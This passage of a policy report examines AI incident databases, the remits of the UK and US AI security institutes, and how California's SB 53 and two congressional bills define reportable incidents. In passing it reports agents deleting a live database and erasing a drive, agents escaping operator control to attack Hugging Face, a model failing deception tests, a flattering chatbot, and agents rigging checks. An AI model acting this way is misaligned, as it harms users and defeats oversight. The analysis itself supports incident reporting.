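This gives 54 incidents inside the remit (21%), 97 outside it (38%) and 106 disputed (41%). NIST's two categories of May 2026 would divide the incidents differently, because its category for harm caused by AI includes both fraud and chatbot harm.

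The disputed groups mix different kinds of case. A foreign state's covert campaign is a national security matter, but a fake video of a local candidate usually isn't. Sexual images of children are clearly inside the remit, but Kyle did not mention sexual deepfakes of adults. At least five of the 12 sexual-imagery titles from May to July mention children, school students or child abuse material. The privacy group includes cloned voices and a robot vacuum cleaner that reportedly exposed camera footage from people's homes.

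Some incidents in the other groups could also fall within a security remit. In at least five of the chatbot cases, users allegedly discussed violent crime with ChatGPT, including a mass shooting at Florida State University. An institute with a criminal misuse team might well want to know about these. Counting all five as within the remit would lower the share outside it from 38% to 36%.

### How far the disputed cases move the total

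If every disputed incident counts as a security matter, 97 of the 257 incidents (38%) fall outside the remit. Counting the 24 privacy and identity cases as outside too raises the share to 47%. Adding political manipulation raises it to 63%, then sexual imagery to 72% and agents to 79%.

For the UK institute, a reasonable middle estimate is that 63% of recorded incidents fall outside its remit. This estimate counts agents as inside the remit because Kyle kept risks from the models themselves. It also counts sexual imagery as inside, although it is unclear whether it belongs there. It counts political fakes and misused identities as outside because Kyle mentioned neither, though the institute still studies persuasion.

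The share is higher for the US centre, because the six tasks Howard Lutnick set for it mention neither fraud nor sexual imagery. If fraud, sexual imagery and privacy cases all fall outside its remit, the share is 75%. If political manipulation does too, the share is 91%, though some of those cases could fall under the centre's task of looking for foreign influence.

An institute may not ask for reports of every incident within its remit. The US centre has publicly requested reports only of incidents in which agents exceed their operators' limits. The agent group makes up 7% of the 257 incidents, which probably overstates the share covered by the request, since the later batch includes ordinary cyber-attacks. Many of the other cases in the group happened in the everyday work of customers, who are not the request's main audience. For example, a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted an education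 company's live database, and Google's Antigravity tool reportedly erased a user's entire drive.

Fraud is the largest group inside the British remit, but developers might be unable to report much of it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Victims of a deepfake advertisement may know which social network showed it to them but not which tool produced it.

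### Do other collections give the same answer?

Older records contain more discrimination and ordinary failures. The AI Incident Database publishes automated labels for 988 of its earlier incidents, using MIT's categories. Of these, 253 concern systems that were not capable or reliable enough, 219 concern discrimination or toxic content, and 109 concern misinformation. Together with about 40 cases of over-reliance and of social or economic harm, these make up the 63% of labelled incidents that lie outside a security remit. The share rises to 80% if influence campaigns, privacy and security failures, and a few other cases, such as misaligned systems, are also counted as outside.

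The upper figure is almost the same as for 2026, but the lower one is 25 percentage points higher. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since MIT's fraud category includes sexual imagery and plagiarism. The mix of incidents has also changed. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents and 57% of the 2025 incidents to malicious actors. A security remit therefore covers a larger share of the recent records than of the older ones. Booth reports that recorded cases of discrimination fell in 2025, which may only mean that journalists had turned to covering deepfakes and chatbots.

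Cyber-attacks and weapons hardly appear in the older records. All but six of the 283 incidents attributed to malicious actors are fraud or influence campaigns. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents drawn from news, puts 18% of its cases under cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm, 12% under fraud and 9% under security weaknesses in AI systems. Its category names are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from which stories each project collected and from RiskNet's later date. An estimate based on RiskNet would put a larger share of incidents inside a security remit.

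### Two studies of how the harm arose

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took the cases from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and excluded the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, each coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement. They assigned each incident up to two harms and as many causes as applied.

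Malicious use was the most common cause, accounting for 198 incidents (40%). Problematic collection or use of data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and hallucination to 56. Even if all the malicious cases counted as security matters, along with 19 in which people used hostile prompts to make a system misbehave, at least 57% of the incidents would fall outside a security remit. The comparable figure for 2026 is 38%. The study included many complaints about companies collecting data without consent and about AI replacing human artists, and such complaints are rare in Atherton's groups.

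When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome, so their figures include some harm that may never have happened. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they assumed this was the wrong decision.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers all kinds of AI and identifies six ways they cause harm. Hoffmann derived the six from a review of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from systems that work as intended but are used in the wrong setting.

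AI failures, including errors and bias, played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents, or 45%. Hoffmann concluded that most incidents were unintentional. Her categories can overlap, so a few of the 89 may also have involved an attacker. In another 48 cases, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI model or built one to cause harm. A security remit could cover both, so the distinction matters much less here than it does for assigning blame. Many such cases probably involve deepfakes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted 296 deepfake incidents in the database up to September 2025, about a quarter of the total.

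Some intentional harm also falls outside a security remit. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. A competition regulator would normally handle such cases.

### What the share cannot show

The share describes the incidents editors recorded, which may differ greatly from those that happened. People submit only some of the press coverage to the database, and Hoffmann expects the database to overrepresent events that attract attention. It therefore probably undercounts discrimination, which usually attracts less attention than a deepfake of a prime minister. Some harms, such as over-reliance on AI in education, build up gradually and never become a single event to record. Companies and governments may also keep cyber-attacks secret, so the share outside a security remit could be too high or too low.

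An editor's interests can change the mix too. Reports of fake media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, so 14 of the 25 political incidents from May to July came from Kosovo. Removing them would change the overall range only slightly, to between 40% and 78%, but would shrink the political group from 41 incidents to 27. Many of the incidents in both batches happened years before the database added them.

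Incident counts also do not measure how dangerous a technology is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that raw counts mix together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. A rise in robotaxi incidents, for example, could come entirely from more robotaxis on the road.

Each incident counts once, however many people it affected. One record concerns a woman in Ontario who reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam. Another concerns Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. A third concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 disaster in Turkey. Security cases also vary in scale, and a single OECD entry covers about 1,200 victims of pornographic deepfakes.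 There is no agreed rule for when repeated failures of one system become separate incidents, so a different way of counting could change the share considerably.

Near-misses inside AI laboratories rarely appear in incident records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only about 2% of incidents in MIT's tracker happened before a system's release. Li and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in development. Atherton's batch also closed before he had processed several major agent incidents from late July. Loss of control, which both institutes have worked on, is therefore probably undercounted.

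A small number of recorded attacks is weak evidence of how bad the next one could be. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presented ratings from more than 270 experts, who placed cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm among the three most severe AI risks of the next five years. For each of the three, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, defined as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, at between 7% and 22%. Nobody can check these forecasts against incident records. But if they are roughly right, an institute could reasonably spend most of its effort on attacks that hardly appear in the database, even though most recorded incidents may lie outside its remit.

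## Could new laws or another body collect the missing reports?

If the institutes concentrate on rare and severe attacks, someone else has to collect reports of more common harms. Some American states already require AI companies to report incidents to a public body, and members of Congress have proposed similar requirements. But lawmakers designed these measures with disasters in mind. California's law would probably not require a report when a chatbot encourages one teenager to kill himself, and it clearly wouldn't when a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

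### What the state laws require

California was the first state to pass such a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

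The office must also let members of the public report incidents, which neither institute is known to do. It asks them on the form to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The office must review companies' reports, but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may pass reports to the federal government, so some could reach the US centre. Everyone else will see only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in January 2027.

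New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said large developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups both laws with SB 53 as frontier-safety statutes closely related to a federal bill on catastrophic risk, which suggests that they also focus on disasters.

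### Two cases under California's definition

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event qualifies if it meets any one of them. The table applies the clauses to a death like Adam Raine's, as his parents describe it, and to a biased hiring tool.

| Clause in SB 53 | A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | A hiring tool marks down women |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury | No | No |
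| A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm | No: too few victims, and no conduct on the law's list | No: no conduct on the list |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Probably not, though the law does not define loss of control | No: nobody dies or is injured |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No | No |

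The catastrophic risk clause applies only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyber-attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

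One suicide fails the test of scale. Sixty suicides linked to the same fault might also fail it, because the company could argue that each conversation was a separate incident. The conduct test would be another obstacle, because encouraging suicide is a crime of its own in California and is not on that test's list.

Loss of control is the families' best argument, because one death is enough in that category. They could cite OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and argue that a model that breaks its developer's rules is out of control. But the California Legislature listed loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks as examples of catastrophic risk, so legislators were probably thinking of a model that escapes human direction. ChatGPT was still answering a user's messages, which is what OpenAI had released it to do.

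The 24-hour rule doesn't oblige a company to alert anyone about a suicidal user either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. GPT-4o may also fall below the law's threshold for training compute. OpenAI has not published how much it used, and SB 53 encourages reports about models below the threshold but doesn't require them.

The hiring tool might fall outside the law regardless of the four clauses, because the duty to report falls on the developer of a frontier model. A software company that builds a screening tool on someone else's model has no such duty. Even if a frontier developer sold the tool, the applicants' lost wages would not count, because they would not result from any conduct on the list.

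A biased model could also cause a death without triggering a report. The hospital model that King's College London examined performed worse for younger patients. If a frontier model had the same weakness and missed a cardiac arrest, the patient might die even though the model stayed under the hospital's control.

#### Some security incidents are missing too

SB 53's reporting duties don't match the institutes' security remit, because some security incidents fall outside them. If a thief copied the weights of the most advanced model in California, the first clause would require the developer to report it only if somebody was hurt. In July 2026, agents that had left their operator's control carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, but no death or injury is known to have followed, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had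 deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The voluntary federal request of October 2026 is broader on this point, because it covers control incidents that harm no one. SB 53 could link the two systems, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would then break California law if it failed to meet that standard, even if the federal government had published it only as advice.

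The October practices are a doubtful candidate, however, because they cover control incidents, which have to come from a model's own uninstructed actions. Under California's law, someone who uses a model to help build a biological weapon could cause a critical safety incident. Either way, accepting the practices would not add reports of chatbot harm or discrimination.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would probably have to widen that definition on its own initiative.

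### Two bills in Congress

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June 2026. He wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful AI system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). As drafted, the bill would require developers to report to the Commerce Secretary within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable event has occurred. The secretary would decide which models and developers to cover, based on their risk to national security or public safety.

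Moran included dangerous behaviour and abilities as well as actual harm. A developer would have to report:

- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive the people testing or operating it, or resist being shut down;
- theft of model weights, credible attempts at theft, or a model trying to copy its own weights outside a test environment;
- abilities that could seriously help someone to carry out cyber-attacks or build weapons of mass destruction;
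- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research, if the developer thinks this has serious implications for security or public safety.

The part of Moran's bill on deception would fill a gap in the October practices, which probably gave OpenAI no reason to report that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed the company's internal tests for deception. The bill also excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the behaviour suggests what the model would do in ordinary use. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the failures if the bill had been law and had covered the model.

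The chatbot death fits none of these categories because the model was not trying to escape control and did not help with an attack or a weapon. The secretary could add other incidents by regulation if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. A future secretary could use this power to require reports of chatbot deaths without a new law from Congress. Adding the hiring tool would stretch the meaning of "public safety" much further.

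Moran's bill also covers some near-misses, but only if luck prevented the harm. If a model gave a would-be attacker working instructions for a nerve agent and he couldn't obtain the ingredients, the developer would have to report it. The developer wouldn't have to report the case if its own filter had blocked the instructions. This limit keeps the number of reports down but excludes cases in which the last of several safeguards held after the others had failed. The October practices have no such limit, so the US centre would learn more from them about safeguards that are close to failing.

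#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill borrows most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement for death or injury from two clauses, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm, and that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in a June draft to 72 hours.

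Under this wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control. The case for reporting the chatbot death is still weak. Families would no longer have to prove injury, but the bill's definitions do not cover loss of control either. A biased hiring tool working normally would still not have to be reported.

Companies and members of the public would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, which might help the states already suing OpenAI over chatbot harm. Trahan's official summary doesn't mention the US centre. Moran's bill doesn't name it either, though the Commerce Secretary could give it the work because it is part of the Commerce Department. Neither proposal therefore guarantees the centre a legal right to the reports.

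#### Could Congress stop states from asking for more?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also restrict what states can collect. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or "incident reporting". It's unclear whether this covers all AI incidents or only those linked to catastrophic risk.

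On the broader reading, a state could not require developers to report adult deaths linked to chatbots. It could probably still require reports of teenagers' deaths, because the bill preserves laws that protect minors. Congress would then have declined to collect reports of most chatbot incidents and also prevented states from collecting some of them.

Trahan has since moved away from this approach. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished on 29 November.

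Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules cost small firms most and may drive some services out of certain states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied at the same event that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's complaint is understandable, and a common federal form for incident reports would meet much of it without limiting which incidents a state can ask about.

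#### Where the bills stand

Moran's bill (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026) and the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) both went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. As of 2 December, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

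Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on both frontier safety and civil rights, but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president can veto what they pass.

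Utah's HB 286 came closer to combining the two subjects. It would have made large developers publish child protection plans for popular chatbots and report safety incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again in 2027.

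Legislators can define incidents more broadly, as the European Union's AI Act does. Its "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify once the reporting duty applies, because the act classes recruitment software as high-risk.

### What Britain might do

The British proposals are less detailed than the American bills but potentially broader. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A bill concerned with human rights would be a natural place to cover discrimination, which the American definitions leave out.

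In 2024, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a more modest proposal, which could have begun without a new regulator. He wanted the government to report incidents in its own use of AI, and he wanted regulators and outside experts to identify the worst gaps. DSIT would then build up the staff to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a trial database.

With reports on the government's own systems, the data protection regulator might have learned sooner about the bias in the police's face-matching software. But the evidence of that bias came from a laboratory test, so a reporting system that accepted only incidents could have missed it. The system would also need to accept evidence of serious faults.

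The government has not adopted either plan. By October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, ministers were preparing legislative changes. If they draft the new duties around such break-ins, the British law could have the same omissions as the American bills.

### Should one specialist body receive everything?

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine American fields, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The table compares the three American measures on these choices.

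| Choice | SB 53 | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Mainly learning | Learning | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services | Developers chosen by the Commerce Secretary, to the secretary | Frontier developers and the public, to a new under secretary |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety and security | Safety and security | Safety and security |
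| How far the danger has developed | Mostly actual harm | Dangerous abilities, behaviour and some near-misses | Harm, stolen weights and loss of control |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The recipient, in confidence | The recipient, in confidence | The recipient, in confidence |
| What happens afterwards | Yearly totals; possible sharing with other bodies | Notice to leaders of Congress; possible sharing with agencies | Yearly totals; copies to attorneys general who ask |

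None of the three asks for reports of rights incidents, which would include discrimination. By contrast, Wei and Heim's study covers safety and rights incidents but leaves out attacks on AI systems.

Their account of how an incident develops also applies to the flattering version of GPT-4o. The fault was a hazard before OpenAI released the model, and the release exposed users to it. If the chatbot then urged someone to stop taking their medicine and a pharmacist talked them out of it, that would be a near-miss. If the person stopped and fell ill, it would be a harm event. A government could ask for reports at any of these stages, and would receive far more if it started with the early ones.

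#### The case for staying narrow

Specialists can do more with reports they understand. Someone who tests models for hacking ability can tell whether an agent broke into a server because it had a new skill or only because the server was poorly secured, but may not know how to assess a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager.

Reports about agents and weapons may also contain instructions that an attacker could reuse. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports on companies' internal use of their models and to limit who can read them. Developers might share less with a body whose staff also handle thousands of public complaints. Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, so they could lose information they already receive if they took on such complaints.

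A common objection to a broader remit is that it would bring in too many reports, but the number depends heavily on what the body asks for. OpenAI's figures suggested that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If one in a thousand of those cases led to a report, the body would receive 1,200 reports a week. If each reader handled 20 a day, or 100 in a working week, it would need 12 readers for this one company. That is expensive for a small institute but manageable for a government. No body, however large, could handle reports of every false answer.

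Other regulators already deal with many cases of ordinary harm, as defenders of a narrow remit also point out. But equality regulators seldom hear about biased software from the companies that use it, and the FTC has only once ordered chatbot companies to supply information.

#### The case for a broader view

Different harms can have the same technical cause. A chatbot that flatters users and an agent that rigs automatic checks may both have learned this behavior because training rewarded something easier to measure than what the developer wanted. A body that saw both kinds of report could notice the resemblance and test the next model for the same problem, though nobody has shown that such comparisons would have given early warning of the 2026 break-ins.

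Evidence from other industries more strongly supports a simpler point, that no single group sees every incident. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed. In an emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families found some that staff had not reported.

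Evidence about AI incidents is probably even more divided. A developer has the conversation and the model's settings, while the family knows what happened afterwards. A system that takes reports only from developers, as Moran's would, could miss the injury.

Some harms also have no obvious regulator, such as dangerous but legal advice from a chatbot that falls outside Britain's Online Safety Act. Relying on sector regulators would leave these harms uncovered.

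#### Learning and blame

A body that took a broad range of reports would have to balance learning from incidents against penalising those responsible, which Wei and Heim consider hard to do. Investigators learn most when people admit mistakes freely, and people do that less if the admission may lead to a fine. In the industries they studied, few systems tried to do both. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for industry and another that lets the public prompt an official audit.

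Moran's solution is to limit what governments can do with a report. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in court, and no public body could use the information in it to regulate or penalise the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Officials could still act on the report to prevent danger, and the developer would remain liable if someone proved the case with independently obtained evidence.

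This seems a reasonable bargain for a hacking incident, but it's harder to defend for a chatbot death, because the developer may hold almost all the evidence. A state attorney general who learned of a dangerous fault from the company's report would have to find separate evidence of it before suing. Families would accept such a rule more readily if their own reports and the conversations on their children's devices remained fully usable in court.

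### One chatbot report, three arrangements

Suppose a chatbot tells a 17-year-old with diabetes that she can safely skip her insulin. She becomes seriously ill but recovers in hospital, and her father finds the conversation. He doesn't know whether the chatbot has told other people the same thing. The company could search its records for similar conversations, but it doesn't know she went to hospital. Since she survived, no coroner will investigate.

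#### A wider remit for the institutes

In this arrangement, the father and the company both report to their national institute. Its staff ask the same model similar questions and find that it gives safe advice at first but unsafe advice after a long conversation. They tell the company, which corrects the model, and they run the same test on future models.

The UK institute could already do much of this, since it tests models and employs researchers who study how chatbots affect people. The US centre has agreements with five large developers but would need to hire people with medical and child protection experience. Some parents might also hesitate to send their child's medical history to a body that works closely with the NSA.

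The report is most likely to go unused because staff put other work first. If it arrives in the same week as an attack by 700 agents, they might not read it for a month. Even if they read it at once, neither institute could force the company to hand over its records or change the product. Besides the need for new staff, the main drawback of collecting these reports would be the risk of losing developers' trust. A minister could also narrow the remit again, as Kyle did in 2025 with a statement and a letter.

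#### One office that passes reports on

Here the father fills in a short public form and the company fills in a technical one. The office recognises that both forms describe the same event and gives them one case number. It sends the case to whichever regulator can act, and sends the institute a copy without the girl's name. Wei and Heim describe MedWatch, a comparable system in American medicine, as one main system with different formats for different reporters.

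This would spare the father from working out who regulates chatbots and let the institute see consumer cases without running a complaints service. The office could compare reports about the same model, and might notice that the insulin advice resembled a complaint made the week before about seizure medicine.

The weak point is the handover, because an office can forward a report to Ofcom but can't extend Ofcom's powers. If the chatbot falls outside the law, the office may record the case as delivered while nobody acts on it. The office should therefore keep responsibility for each case until a recipient accepts it, and publish the number of cases that nobody accepts. Parliament or Congress would then have direct evidence of where a regulator is missing.

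This would probably be the most expensive arrangement to set up. The government would have to create and staff the office, pass laws allowing it to share personal information, and protect a database of intimate conversations from the hackers it would attract. It would also have to keep the company's technical account separate from any penalty case, or the company's lawyers would make sure the account contained very little.

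#### Separate regulators with a common form

Dixon and Frase proposed a version of this arrangement, in which government, industry and non-profit organisations collect reports separately but use the same standard. It needs no new body, and each regulator keeps the cases it understands best. A medicines regulator, for example, may know much more than an AI institute about what happens when a patient stops taking insulin.

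The common form won't help if the father gives up before he files a report. He has to guess whether to approach a health regulator, a consumer agency, Ofcom or a state attorney general, and the first one he tries may tell him that chatbots aren't its responsibility.

Even reports that reach a regulator could remain scattered. If ten families report the same fault and their reports are split evenly among five regulators, each regulator receives two and may not notice a pattern. Aviation avoids this because the Federal Aviation Administration combines reports from many systems and identifies duplicates. British bodies don't always tell one another about AI faults even when they are in regular contact, as happened with the police software.

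The starting cost would be low, but every regulator would have to change its forms and maintain them. Someone would also have to pay for a shared database and keep checking it, and this work would be easy to cut when money is short because each regulator can carry on without it.

#### Which would work best?

For the father's report, the intake office is the best of the three options, as long as the institute receives copies and regulators have to say whether they accept a case. The common form would be a useful first step, because a later intake office would need one anyway. Widening the institutes' remit makes most sense for technical investigation, which few other public bodies can do.

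None of these arrangements would collect much more information about the hiring tool, because rejected applicants would seldom know enough to file a report. The employer or the software company would have to test the tool's results and report what it found, as Colorado's 2024 law required. For discrimination, a legal duty to test and report would therefore achieve more than changing who receives the reports.
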